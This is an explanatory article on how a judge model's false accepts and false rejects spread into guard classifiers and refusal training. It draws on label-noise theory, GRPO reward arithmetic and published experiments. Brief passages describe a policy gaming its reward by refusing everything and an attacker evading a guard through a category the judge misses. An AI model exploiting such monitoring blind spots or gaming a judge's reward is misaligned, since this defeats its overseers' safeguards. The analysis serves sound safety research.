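# How a judge model's mistakes spread when its verdicts train AI safeguards

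## How a judge's verdicts become training data for a safeguard

In AI training, a judge is a model that reads a piece of text and returns a verdict, either a label such as "safe" or "harmful" or a score somewhere in between. Some judges are general-purpose language models with a grading prompt, and others are reward models, which output only a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses one name for both.

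The safeguard trained on a judge's verdicts may be a guard classifier, a model that screens a chatbot's prompts and replies by labelling each one safe or harmful. It may also be the chatbot's own refusal behaviour, meaning which requests it declines and what it offers instead. Judges make mistakes, and a training algorithm cannot distinguish mistaken verdicts from correct ones.

People used to supply most of these labels. Engadget's *Anthropic explains how Claude's AI constitution protects it against adversarial inputs* describes the AI company Anthropic's earlier practice, in which contractors compared two replies from a model and picked the more helpful or the more harmless. This method exposes people to disturbing text and scales badly. Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, trained two small language models to give safer replies, and every run produced 76,800 replies to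 score (300 steps, 32 prompts a step, 8 replies a prompt). A person who spent one minute on each reply would need 1,280 hours for a single run. Their judge, a commercial model named Jev, rescored a test set of 4,324 items for 14 US cents. General-purpose judges cost more. In *Autorubric* (2026), a Gemini model graded about 12,800 replies, each against seven or so criteria, for roughly 12 US dollars. That is about a tenth of a cent per reply, nearly 30 times Jev's price per item.

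Rules also change, which can make hand-made labels outdated. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is not given the rulebook, the written safety rules it is supposed to enforce. It infers the rules from thousands of hand-labelled examples, so a new rule means retraining. The judge that OpenAI released takes a rulebook and a text, reasons about how the rulebook applies to the text, and outputs a conclusion. A developer who edits the rulebook gets new verdicts the same day. OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of this judge by rewarding it for matching the verdicts of human experts, so human labels still influence the safeguard, but indirectly, through the judge.

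### Verdicts as labels for a guard classifier

A judge that reasons at length is too slow and expensive to check everything on a large service. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches, and that it first runs small, fast classifiers to decide which content the reasoning model should check. It also says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the reasoning model. Developers therefore want small guard classifiers because they are faster and cheaper to run and can be more accurate, and a judge is the cheapest source of labels for training them.

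The developer collects a large set of prompts and replies, records the judge's verdict on each, and trains the smaller model to reproduce those verdicts. Researchers call a recorded verdict a pseudo-label, because it is treated as true in training even though a model produced it. They call the procedure distillation, the judge the teacher, and the smaller model the student. Alibaba's Qwen team built its Qwen3Guard classifiers this way, labelling data by a vote among its own language models, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025).

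*A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes a smaller project whose training corpus had no labels in the categories the developers wanted. They compared several candidate teachers and chose Llama Guard 3 8B, an existing guard classifier, which scored highest with a macro-F1 of 0.517 out of 1. (F1 combines the share of harmful items a model catches with the share of its alarms that are right, and "macro" means the score is averaged over categories.) Llama Guard then labelled every row once, and its label became the "authoritative training target". The developers kept the corpus's original labels only to check how often they agreed with the teacher. They never used the teacher to label the test set, because a student's score on any test labelled by its teacher measures agreement with the teacher, mistakes included.

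Other projects check the verdicts before adding them to the training set. In *DT-Guard* (2026), the language model GLM-5.1 annotated a raw pool of 1.9 million samples from public datasets that already had labels of some kind. Samples where its verdict matched the existing label were accepted without further checks, while the rest went through rounds of voting and expert verification. This process can't catch errors that GLM-5.1 shares with the existing labels.

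*CHILLGuard* (2026), a Chinese-language guard classifier, was trained on labels chosen by the majority vote of a jury of models. The jury's label matched the consensus of three trained human annotators 86.4% of the time. If that rate held across all 405,007 training samples, about 55,000 labels would differ from what the annotators would have chosen, though some of these differences may be about which of 31 risk categories applies rather than whether the text is harmful.

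### Verdicts as rewards for a policy

A guard classifier learns from a fixed set of text, but in reinforcement learning the model being trained, called the policy, writes its own replies. A judge scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The training uses these scores instead of correct answers. After each adjustment, the policy writes new replies, which the judge must also score. Liu and colleagues found that a reasoning judge can need at least as much computing power as the policy, and they set aside as many machines for hosting their judges as for training.

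The commonest algorithm in the studies that follow is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. Its central idea is that a reward means little until it is compared with others for the same prompt, since some prompts are easy and some are hard. The policy therefore writes a group of G replies to one prompt, the judge gives each a reward r, and the algorithm works out each reply's advantage A. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, give the formula:

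A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / (std(r_1, …, r_G) + ε)

The mean and standard deviation (std) are calculated over the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes a reply more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. If all the replies in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. Many set-ups add a "KL penalty", which grows as the policy moves further from the starting model.

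One wrong verdict can change the training signal for every reply in a group. Suppose the policy writes eight replies, two of them acceptable, and the judge gives those two a 1 and the rest a 0. The mean is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.73 for the acceptable replies and −0.58 for the others. If the judge passes one harmful reply by mistake, the mean rises to 0.375 and that reply's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, so training encourages a reply it should have discouraged. The advantage of each acceptable reply falls from +1.73 to +1.29, and training discourages the five remaining bad replies more strongly than before.

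OpenAI used rewards from judge models to train GPT-5's refusal behaviour. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two stages. The developers first collect example answers from a model given the rulebook, use a judge to remove the unsafe ones, and train on the rest. They then use reinforcement learning with two reward models. One scores how well a reply follows the rulebook (s), from 0 for a severe violation to 1 for full compliance. The other scores how helpful the reply is (h), also from 0 to 1, and a good refusal that offers safe alternatives can score high. The reward is the product, r = h × s.

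Multiplying the scores is meant to give an unsafe reply no reward, however useful it is. It also makes a mistaken verdict more harmful. Suppose a reply with working instructions for something dangerous scores h = 0.9, while a polite refusal of the same prompt scores h = 0.6. With correct verdicts, the instructions get a reward of 0 and the refusal gets 0.6. If the instructions wrongly get a safety score of 1, their reward is 0.9, and they beat the refusal because they are more useful.

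Newer laboratories have also adopted the practice. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Reflection, which developed the Beam model, reserves a fixed 5% of the training mixture in one reinforcement-learning stage for safety tasks. These range from single questions to jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) and software tool use. Reflection's judge scores replies to both harmful and harmless tasks. Without the harmless tasks, the model being trained could earn full marks by refusing everything. The Qwen team encountered this risk when it used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as the reward.

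Sometimes the verdicts help train a reward model, which is then used to train the policy. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA trained a reward model on pairs of replies to prefer the "chosen" reply over the "rejected" one. A content-moderation classifier helped sort the replies. On safe prompts, it checked that the chosen reply was safe, and on harmful prompts, it picked out harmful replies to reject. When the classifier misses harmful content in a chosen reply to a safe prompt, the reward model learns to prefer that reply, and the policy then learns from the reward model.

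### Verdicts on a system's own output

In the arrangements so far the judge and the safeguard are different models. They can also be one model, or successive versions of one.

The idea goes back to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The Decoder's *Anthropic thinks Apple's business terms could be good for humanity* outlines its two phases. In the first phase, the model criticises its own answers against a list of principles. The second phase is reinforcement learning, for which the model itself chooses the safer of two outputs. Neither phase uses human-written data on harmlessness.

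Anthropic's current practice still feeds a model's judgments back into training, but across successive models. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, which accompanied a new rulebook in January 2026, Claude uses that rulebook to write training conversations, produce replies that follow it and rank possible responses. Anthropic can use all of this to train future Claude models, so a ranking that one version gets wrong may affect the version that does the next ranking.

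*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes a method for tasks that no simple program can check. The model being trained also grades replies against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves its grading and its writing together. DeepSeek reports that this needs only a small set of human annotations. The method is described for hard-to-check tasks in general, not safety in particular, but it is the clearest recent case of a judge that changes along with the model it trains.

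A judge inside the training loop is trained on its own earlier verdicts, so it can get better or worse from round to round, whereas a separate, fixed judge makes the same mistakes on the same text throughout.

### False accepts, false rejects and J

A judge makes a false accept when it passes something that should have failed, such as a harmful reply. If the rulebook asks for an answer, passing a needless refusal is also a false accept. A judge makes a false reject when it fails something that should have passed. The false accept rate, α, is the share of unacceptable items that the judge passes, and the false reject rate, β, is the share of acceptable items that it fails.

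"False positive" refers to opposite errors in research on rewards and research on guard classifiers. In research on rewards, a pass is the positive result, so Gupta and Joshi define a false positive as a reward for a wrong response. In research on guard classifiers, the positive result is an alarm. The developers of the distillation recipe favored Llama Guard for its "benign false-positive rate" of 0.068, which is the share of harmless text it flagged. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's work on guard classifiers against jailbreaks, uses the phrase in the same way.

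| Correct verdict | Judge's verdict | Name and rate | Reward papers | Guard papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | Pass | False accept, α | False positive | False negative |
| Pass | Fail | False reject, β | False negative | False positive |

Youden's index, J, puts the two rates into one number:

J = 1 − α − β

J is the difference between the judge's chance of passing an acceptable item, 1 − β, and its chance of passing an unacceptable one, α. A perfect judge has J = 1. A judge that passes acceptable and unacceptable items equally often has J = 0, and its verdicts carry no information, even if it passes 95% of all items. When J is negative, the verdicts are misleading because the judge passes unacceptable items more often than acceptable ones.

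Two judges with similar values of J can make different kinds of mistakes. Among the measurements that Gupta and Joshi collect, a language model that checked mathematics answers accepted about a third of the wrong ones (α = 0.336) and rejected 16% of the correct ones (β = 0.162), which makes J about 0.50. A reward model for mathematics accepted only 2% of wrong answers (α = 0.02) but rejected 39% of correct ones (β = 0.392), which makes J about 0.59.

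Suppose a judge has α = 0.30 and β = 0.05, so that J = 0.65. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy, but some real judges also lean towards acceptance. Lee and colleagues found that Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful replies with high confidence and never flagged a harmless one with high confidence. Given 1,000 replies, of which 100 are unacceptable, the invented judge passes 30 of the unacceptable replies and rejects the other 70. It also rejects 45 of the 900 good replies. Its verdicts are right 92.5% of the time, but 45 of its 115 rejections, or 39%, are wrong.

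So the label "harmful" is much less trustworthy than the accuracy figure suggests. This judge wrongly rejects only 5% of acceptable replies, but acceptable replies outnumber unacceptable ones nine to one, so that 5% is still a lot of replies. If 500 of the 1,000 replies were unacceptable, the same judge would make only 25 wrong rejections out of 375, about 7%, but it would pass 150 unacceptable replies instead of 30. As a policy improves during training, it produces fewer unacceptable replies. Once only 10 in 1,000 are unacceptable, almost nine in ten of the same judge's rejections are mistakes.

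### When the verdict is right and the rulebook is wrong

Both error rates, α and β, are measured against the verdict that the rulebook calls for. If a judge applies a bad rule perfectly, both rates are zero, but the safeguard still learns the wrong thing.

For example, OpenAI's earlier rulebook on illicit behaviour required models to refuse any prompt that sought, or too closely resembled, advice or instructions for wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues report that the company replaced this with a test of whether the reply would materially lower the barrier to harm. Under the new rule, a model may describe in broad terms how car thieves operate. A judge that applied the old rulebook perfectly would have failed that answer every time, so improving the judge would not have changed the verdict.

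A model can also learn more from a rule than the rule states. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) discuss teaching a model to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when that doesn't serve the person. They worry that the model would generalise from this rule and come to put covering itself ahead of other people's needs. They also expect the document to be unclear or contradictory in places, which leaves some texts with no settled correct verdict.

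In practice, wrong verdicts and misconceived rules are easy to confuse, because both show up as disagreement with somebody's labels. The Qwen team found that one guard classifier agreed with one public benchmark but was far too strict by the standards of another. Gupta and Joshi insist on separating the two faults because a more accurate judge fixes wrong verdicts but not a misconceived rule. The discussion below covers wrong verdicts and assumes that the rules are sound.

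Even on that assumption, specialists disagree about whether the trained safeguard makes fewer mistakes than its judge, the same mistakes, or more. Training uses the judge's 925 correct verdicts together with its 75 wrong ones, which passed 30 harmful replies and failed 45 good ones, often in repeated rounds.

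## The case that labelling mistakes average out

Label-noise theory, the study of what a learner can recover from partly wrong labels, suggests that a guard classifier can make fewer mistakes than the judge that labelled its training data. Training fits the classifier to a rule that matches as many of the judge's verdicts as possible, rather than storing each verdict. The invented judge with α = 0.30 passes 30 of every 100 harmful replies. If nothing in the wording distinguishes those 30 from the other 70, no rule can fit both groups, and the best-fitting rule correctly calls all 100 harmful.

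### Random flips

Angluin and Laird proved the basic result in *Learning From Noisy Examples* (1988). They imagine a new customs official who learns to recognise smugglers by appearance, from searches that sometimes miss contraband or wrongly implicate an innocent traveller. In their model, each label is independently wrong with the same probability r, which is below one half. The learner has a finite list of candidate rules and picks the one that disagrees with the fewest labels.

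Suppose a rule is wrong about a share d of all cases. It disagrees with a label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

disagreement rate = d(1 − r) + (1 − d)r = r + (1 − 2r)d

The correct rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with a share r of the labels, and every other rule disagrees with more. Noise narrows the gap between good and bad rules, but it can't reverse their order while r stays below one half. At r = 0.30 the gap is 40% of its size with clean labels. The number of examples the proof requires grows with the inverse square of the gap, so it is 6.25 times as high as with clean labels. At r = 0.45 it is 100 times as high. Since a judge's labels are cheap, a developer can often make up for random error with more data.

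This theorem is about how much information the labels contain. Angluin and Laird also showed that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can be computationally infeasible, even when the candidate rules are very simple, so a practical training algorithm may not find it.

Still, in one direct test, wrong training labels only slightly reduced a guard classifier's performance. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) describes flipping a growing share of the training labels of LeanGuard, a guard with 395 million parameters. LeanGuard's F1 score fell by only 0.81 points (out of 100) for every 10% of labels flipped, and was still 80.56 with 30% flipped. A smaller model, T5, lost 1.55 points per 10%. The paper calls this robustness to "realistic label noise", but the flips were random and equally likely in both directions, which is the easiest kind of noise for a model to handle.

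### Unequal error rates move the cutoff

Real labelling errors often go in one direction. *Protect* (2025) used a teacher model to relabel the training data for a set of guard classifiers for businesses. The teacher changed about 21% of the original labels, mostly from a wrong fail to a pass.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels*, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013) studied errors of this kind, which they call class-conditional noise. The chance of a mistake depends on the correct label, so α and β can differ, but not on anything else about the text.

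Let η(x) be the true probability that text x is harmful. It can lie between 0 and 1 because a text doesn't always settle the matter. A question about picking locks may come from a locksmith or a burglar, for instance. The judge can label x harmful in two ways. Either x is harmful and the judge catches it, with probability (1 − α)η(x), or x is harmless and the judge flags it by mistake, with probability β(1 − η(x)). Adding the two gives:

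P(judge labels x harmful) = (1 − α)η(x) + β(1 − η(x)) = β + (1 − α − β)η(x)

This is a straight line in η(x) with slope J, Youden's index. If J is above zero, a text that is more likely to be harmful is also more likely to be labelled "harmful". A guard that learns the judge's labelling probabilities therefore ranks texts correctly, even though the probabilities it learns are wrong.

The error comes from the cutoff. With α = 0.30 and β = 0.05, the line is 0.05 + 0.65η(x). A guard that flags a text when the predicted probability exceeds 0.5 therefore flags it only when 0.05 + 0.65η(x) > 0.5, or η(x) > 0.69. It passes every text whose true probability of harm lies between 0.5 and 0.69. Lowering the cutoff to the line's value at η(x) = 0.5, which is 0.05 + 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.375, fixes this.

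| True probability of harm | Probability that the judge labels it harmful | Guard with cutoff 0.5 | Guard with cutoff 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.40 | 0.31 | Pass | Pass |
| 0.60 | 0.44 | Pass | Flag |
| 0.80 | 0.57 | Flag | Flag |
| 1 | 0.70 | Flag | Flag |

This affects only borderline texts. Clearly harmless and clearly harmful texts, at 0.05 and 0.70, fall on the correct sides of both cutoffs. So a judge that misses 30% of clearly harmful texts could, in the ideal case, train a guard that misses none of them.

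When α and β are equal, the cutoff stays at 0.5 and needs no correction. Natarajan and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a standard test set, equally in both directions, and the accuracy of an ordinary classifier fell only from 90.8% to 88.5%. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, proved that this symmetry is necessary as well as sufficient, so any other pattern of errors will change the best classifier for at least some data.

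### Correcting the loss

A developer who knows the error rates can also correct for them during training. A classifier learns by minimising a loss, a penalty that is large when its prediction is far from the label. The simplest correction from Natarajan and colleagues multiplies the loss by a different weight for each label. In the running example, the weight is 0.625 for a "harmful" label and 0.375 for a "safe" one. The "harmful" label gets more weight because this judge rarely labels a safe text "harmful", while many of the texts it labels "safe" are harmful.

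Their other correction changes the loss so that the judge's mistakes cancel out on average. Write ℓ(harmful) for the penalty the guard would pay if the correct label were "harmful", and ℓ(safe) likewise. The guard then pays:

- when the judge's label is "harmful": [(1 − β)ℓ(harmful) − αℓ(safe)] / J
- when the judge's label is "safe": [(1 − α)ℓ(safe) − βℓ(harmful)] / J

With the running example's rates, the two penalties are 1.46ℓ(harmful) − 0.46ℓ(safe) and 1.08ℓ(safe) − 0.08ℓ(harmful). A truly harmful text gets the first penalty 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, so the average is exactly ℓ(harmful), as if the judge had made no mistake. The drawback is that dividing by J magnifies the random variation in the training data, by about one and a half times when J = 0.65 and ten times when J = 0.1.

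In *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016) extended this "backward" correction to any number of labels and added a "forward" correction, which adjusts the prediction instead of the loss. If the guard estimates that a text is harmful with probability 1, the forward correction converts this to 0.70 before comparing it with the judge's label, so the guard can still predict 1 even though 30% of the labels contradict it.

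One of their tests resembles the running example. They trained a network to tell positive film reviews from negative ones after flipping 40% of the labels in one direction and 5% in the other. Accuracy fell from 86.7% with clean labels to 58.1%. The forward correction raised it to 80.9% when they used the true flip rates and to 73.0% when they had to estimate them. A different network trained on the same reviews lost less accuracy, and the correction worked almost as well with estimated rates (84.2%) as with true ones (84.7%).

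The most direct way to estimate the rates is to have experts relabel a sample and count the judge's mistakes. Patrini and colleagues also describe a method that needs no correct labels. It assumes that some texts are certainly harmful and some certainly harmless. The judge labels the certainly harmful texts harmful with probability 1 − α and the certainly harmless ones harmful with probability β, which are the two ends of the line. A developer can therefore train a network on the judge's labels, run it on many texts, and use the highest and lowest probabilities it predicts as estimates of 1 − α and β. In the running example these are 0.70 and 0.05, which gives α = 0.30 and β = 0.05.

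Natarajan and colleagues instead tried many rates and kept those that worked best on held-out noisy data. In their tests, using somewhat wrong rates usually did little harm.

With several labellers, a training algorithm can estimate how reliable each one is from the pattern of their labels. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) treats each label as a mixture of the right answer and a uniform random guess, and estimates the proportions while fine-tuning the language model. This beat ordinary fine-tuning in 152 of 162 settings with simulated labellers, by 5.0 percentage points on average. But each labeller gets a single reliability score for a whole task, so a judge that is reliable in English and unreliable in Swahili would get a score somewhere in between.

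### When the mistakes follow a pattern

Now suppose the judge's error rates vary between kinds of text, such as different topics, languages or writing styles. Take a kind whose texts are all clearly harmful. If the judge misses 40% of them, 60% of the labels are "harmful", and after one round of training an ideal guard with a cutoff of 0.5 flags all of these texts. If the judge misses 60%, most of the labels are "safe", and the guard misses every text of that kind.

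Angluin and Laird already gave a small example of this problem. Two items belong to the class that the learner should recognise. The rarer item makes up 10% of the data, and 60% of its labels are wrong. The other makes up 90%, and 48% of its labels are wrong. Fewer than half of all labels are wrong, but a learner that picks the best-fitting rule still picks the wrong one, because the correct rule disagrees with 49.2% of the labels and the rule that leaves out the rarer item disagrees with only 47.2%.

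Patrini and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits show the same reversal in a trained network. They relabelled some images of five of the ten digits, changing some 2s to 7s, some 3s to 8s, and so on. When they changed 20% of the labels for each of those digits, about 10% of all labels were wrong, but the network misread only 2.5% of the test images. When they changed 60%, about 30% of all labels were wrong and the network misread 47% of the test images. That is close to the error rate of a network that misreads nearly every image of the five affected digits and almost none of the others. The forward correction raised accuracy to 97.3% when the researchers supplied the true relabelling rates, but only to 64.9% when they estimated them.

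An average error rate can hide such a reversal. Suppose that harmful texts come in ten equally common kinds, and that the judge misses 25% of the texts in each of nine kinds and 75% of those in the tenth. Its overall α is still 0.30. The ideal guard misses nothing in the nine kinds and everything in the tenth, so its overall miss rate is 10%, a third of the judge's. But an attacker can always get past it by writing texts of the tenth kind.

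Lowering the cutoff to 0.375 helps a little. The guard then flags a kind as long as the judge labels more than 37.5% of it harmful, so the judge can miss up to 62.5% of a clearly harmful kind before the guard starts to pass it. The guard now catches the kind with the 60% miss rate but still passes the one with the 75% miss rate. It also blocks all of a harmless kind, such as medical questions about overdoses, if the judge wrongly flags 40% of it.

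A fixed judge repeats its mistakes on the same text, so those mistakes are not truly random. They act as if they were random only if the guard cannot distinguish the texts the judge gets wrong from similar texts it gets right. A guard that could distinguish every text from every other, and had unlimited data, would fit the labels best by copying the judge exactly, mistakes included. Whether an error is random or patterned therefore depends on the guard as well as the judge.

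### Theorems for text-dependent errors

Several theorems show when errors that depend on the text are harmless. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) lets the error rate vary between texts, but assumes that the judge is as likely to miss the harm in a given text, if it is harmful, as to raise a false alarm, if it is not. If the error rate is below one half for every text, a guard that becomes as good as possible at predicting the noisy labels also becomes as good as possible at predicting the correct ones. Until then, the limit on the guard's excess error (its error beyond the unavoidable minimum) depends on the highest error rate for any text. If that rate is 0.4, the excess error may be up to five times as large on correct labels as on noisy ones.

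Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, allow the two rates to differ as well. Write α(x) and β(x) for the judge's rates on text x, and suppose they add up to less than 1. For a text that is more likely harmful than not, the best decision survives when:

α(x) − β(x) < (2η(x) − 1)(1 − α(x) − β(x))

A mirror-image condition covers texts that are probably harmless. Both earlier results follow from the inequality for probably harmful texts. For a clearly harmful text, η(x) = 1, it reduces to α(x) < 0.5, which separates the 40% case from the 60% case. Substituting α = 0.30 and β = 0.05 gives η(x) > 0.69, the shifted cutoff.

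Zhu and colleagues studied what happens when the condition fails for some texts. Let ε be the share of texts on which the best classifier for the noisy labels disagrees with the best classifier for the correct labels. They proved that, with two possible labels, any method that uses only noisy labels has a worst-case excess error of at least ε/2, however much data it has. Ordinary training that ignores the noise has an excess error of at most ε, plus a term that shrinks as the data grow. So if a developer has only the judge's labels, elaborate noise-handling methods cannot do much better in the worst case than ordinary training. Im and Grigas (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, with a lower bound on the error proportional to the noise level.

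Sometimes ε is far smaller than the raw error rate. Zhu and colleagues studied a set of photographs in which 40.21% of the human labels were wrong, and estimated that ε was at most 4%. A simple classifier trained on those labels was 95.71% accurate. But the photographs belong to ten classes, so the wrong labels can be spread over nine alternatives, and the correct label only needs to be the most common one. A guard classifier that chooses between "safe" and "harmful" has less room for error, because every mistake adds to the same wrong label and the correct label needs an outright majority.

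Most of these guarantees also apply to only one way of using the guard. Menon and colleagues proved that even when the two error rates are equal to each other on every text, only a cutoff of 0.5 carries over from noisy to correct labels. Developers often want a different cutoff. If missing harm is much worse than a false alarm, they may want to flag any text with at least a 20% chance of being harmful. The matching cutoff on the guard's output is 0.26 for texts where the judge errs 10% of the time and 0.38 for texts where it errs 30% of the time, so no single cutoff is right for both.

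The ranking of texts can also be wrong. Suppose text A is harmful with probability 0.9 but is of a kind where the judge misses 40% of harm, while text B is harmful with probability 0.7 and is of a kind where the judge misses only 5%. With β = 0.05 for both, the judge labels A harmful with probability 0.545 and B with probability 0.68, so a guard trained on these labels ranks B as more dangerous. Menon and colleagues showed that the ranking survives, under some further conditions, if the judge's mistakes become rarer as texts become clearer. That pattern is plausible for human annotators but may be less true of model judges, since Jev, for one, passed some harmful replies with high confidence.

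### Why the judge's labels cannot settle the matter

For any kind of text, a developer can observe only the share that the judge labels harmful. In the example with ten kinds, that share is 25% for the tenth kind. These texts could all be harmful, with the judge missing three quarters of them. They could also all be harmless, with the judge raising false alarms on a quarter, or the judge could be perfect and a quarter of them harmful. The guard should flag all of them in the first case and none in the second. The formula has one known quantity on the left and three unknown ones on the right (α(x), β(x) and η(x)), and more labels from the same judge only make the estimate of the known quantity more precise.

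The estimation methods above get around this problem by assuming that the error rates are the same for every text. If that assumption is false, they can give a confident but wrong answer. For the ten kinds, the highest predicted probability would be 0.75, which comes from the nine kinds that the judge handles well. Taking β to be 0.05, Patrini and colleagues' method would therefore give α = 0.25. After correction, texts of the tenth kind would appear harmful with probability (0.25 − 0.05) / 0.70, or about 29%, when the true figure is 100%. Testing on held-out labels from the same judge would not expose the mistake, because those labels contain it too. To estimate ε for their photographs, Zhu and colleagues needed a second classifier trained on correct labels.

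Patrini and colleagues also tried their corrections on a million clothing photographs with naturally occurring labelling errors, using 50,000 images with curated labels to estimate the error rates. The forward correction raised accuracy only from 68.94% to 69.84%. A network trained on just the 50,000 curated images did better, reaching 75.19%, and training the corrected network further on those images raised its accuracy to 80.38%. One likely reason the correction alone helped so little is that real mistakes depend on the image and not only on its class, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

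### Limited data and memorization

These arguments assume an ideal guard that has seen enough examples of every kind of text to learn how the judge labels it, but many kinds are rare in real training sets. Suppose the judge misses 40% of a harmful kind and the guard learns about that kind only from its own examples. With 11 examples, there is about a one in four chance that most of them are labelled "safe". With 101 examples, the chance falls to about 2%. Mistakes that would average out in a large sample may therefore persist in the rare languages and unusual topics for which a developer has little data.

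Whether labelling mistakes average out also depends on the learning method. Cannings and colleagues simulated data in which one class was nine times as common as the other, and flipped 30% of the labels at random. Two standard methods, nearest neighbours and support vector machines, approached the lowest possible error as the data grew. A third, linear discriminant analysis, worked very well with perfect labels, but with the flipped labels its error stayed above that minimum no matter how many examples it had.

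Large neural networks have a different weakness, in that they can memorize individual labels, including wrong ones. According to Patrini and colleagues, a powerful network with unlimited data shouldn't, in principle, need any correction for many kinds of noise, but a correction can still help when data is limited. When Zhu and colleagues trained a whole image classifier on noisy labels, its accuracy fell steadily as they added noise. Accuracy hardly changed when they instead took a network that had learned its features without those labels and trained only a simple final layer on them.

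Guard classifiers usually start from a pre-trained language model, which may be why labelling errors did so little harm to LeanGuard even though its developers trained more than the final layer. But the errors added to LeanGuard's training labels were random, so there was no pattern for it to learn. A more capable guard can distinguish more kinds of text, which also makes it better at learning whatever its judge's mistakes have in common.

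## The case that mistaken rewards only slow learning

A guard classifier learns to reproduce its judge's verdicts, but a policy trained with GRPO learns only from how replies to the same prompt compare. A judge that passes many harmful replies can still improve the policy, as long as it passes acceptable replies more often (J above zero). *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) builds a theory on this comparison and concludes that, under that condition, random errors change how fast a policy improves but not where it ends up.

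### How the share of bad replies changes

Take a single prompt, and let p be the probability that the policy's reply to it is bad, meaning that the judge should fail it. The judge passes a good reply with probability 1 − β and a bad one with probability α, so the share of replies that pass is:

q = (1 − β)(1 − p) + αp = 1 − β − Jp

Each reward is 1 or 0, so the standard deviation of the rewards is σ(p) = √(q(1 − q)).

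In a large group, GRPO's formula gives an average advantage of (1 − β − q)/σ(p) for a good reply and (α − q)/σ(p) for a bad one. When we subtract the second from the first, q cancels:

advantage gap = (1 − β − α)/σ(p) = J/σ(p)

The next step converts this gap into a change in p. Rad and colleagues write p as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a number that training adjusts. Each update moves z by the average of the advantage multiplied by the effect of z on the log-probability of the reply. That effect is 1 − p for a bad reply and −p for a good one. Bad replies occur with probability p and good ones with probability 1 − p, so both terms contain p(1 − p). With η as the learning rate:

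dz/dt = ηp(1 − p) × (bad reply's advantage − good reply's advantage) = −ηp(1 − p)J/σ(p)

A small change in z changes p by p(1 − p) times as much, which gives:

dp/dt = −η(J/σ(p))p²(1 − p)²

All the other factors are positive when p is between 0 and 1, so the sign of J decides the direction:

- When J is above zero, p falls towards 0 and the policy learns.
- When J is zero, p has no tendency to rise or fall, and only chance moves it.
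- When J is below zero, p rises towards 1 and training makes the policy worse.

At exactly p = 1 nothing changes, because training cannot reward a good reply that the policy never writes.

The condition J > 0 is easier to meet than the one for a guard classifier. A guard has to classify each text correctly, so even an ideal one with a cutoff of 0.5 fails on a clearly harmful kind of text if its judge misses 60% of it. But if that judge wrongly rejects only 5% of acceptable replies, J is 0.35, and a policy still learns to stop writing the harmful ones because acceptable replies score higher on average.

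The derivation assumes that every bad reply to a prompt is equally likely to pass, so it leaves out errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

### How much slower

When p is already small and β is above zero, σ(p) is close to σ₀ = √(β(1 − β)), and the equation simplifies to dp/dt = −η(J/σ₀)p². Its solution approaches p = σ₀/(ηJt), so the time needed to reach a given small p is proportional to σ₀/J. At β = 0.05, raising α from 0 to 0.30 lowers J from 0.95 to 0.65 and leaves σ₀ unchanged. Training to the same small p therefore takes about 1.46 times as long (0.95/0.65).

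False rejects slow this last stage more than their effect on J suggests. If a judge never rejects a good reply, almost every reward in a nearly perfect group is 1. The standard deviation is then tiny, so the occasional bad reply that the judge catches gets a very large negative advantage. p then falls as 1/t², and training must run ten times as long to cut a small p to a hundredth of its value. With any false rejects, p eventually falls only as 1/t, and the same cut requires training a hundred times as long.

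Rad and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb in which training time grows as 1/J, so J = 0.5 roughly doubles it. In the running example (α = 0.30, β = 0.05), training would take 1.54 times as long as with a perfect judge under this rule. Solving the full equation from p = 0.5 gives about 1.6 times as long to reach p = 0.05 and about 2.3 times as long to reach p = 0.01. The rule is therefore reasonable for a rough safeguard but too optimistic for one that must almost never fail.

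### Experiments with random flips

To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They used 10,239 training problems, eight replies per problem and no KL penalty. Unit tests determined whether each program was correct, and the researchers then flipped some of the results at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt. The results after two passes through the training data, averaged over five runs, were:

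| J | α | β | Held-out problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16% |

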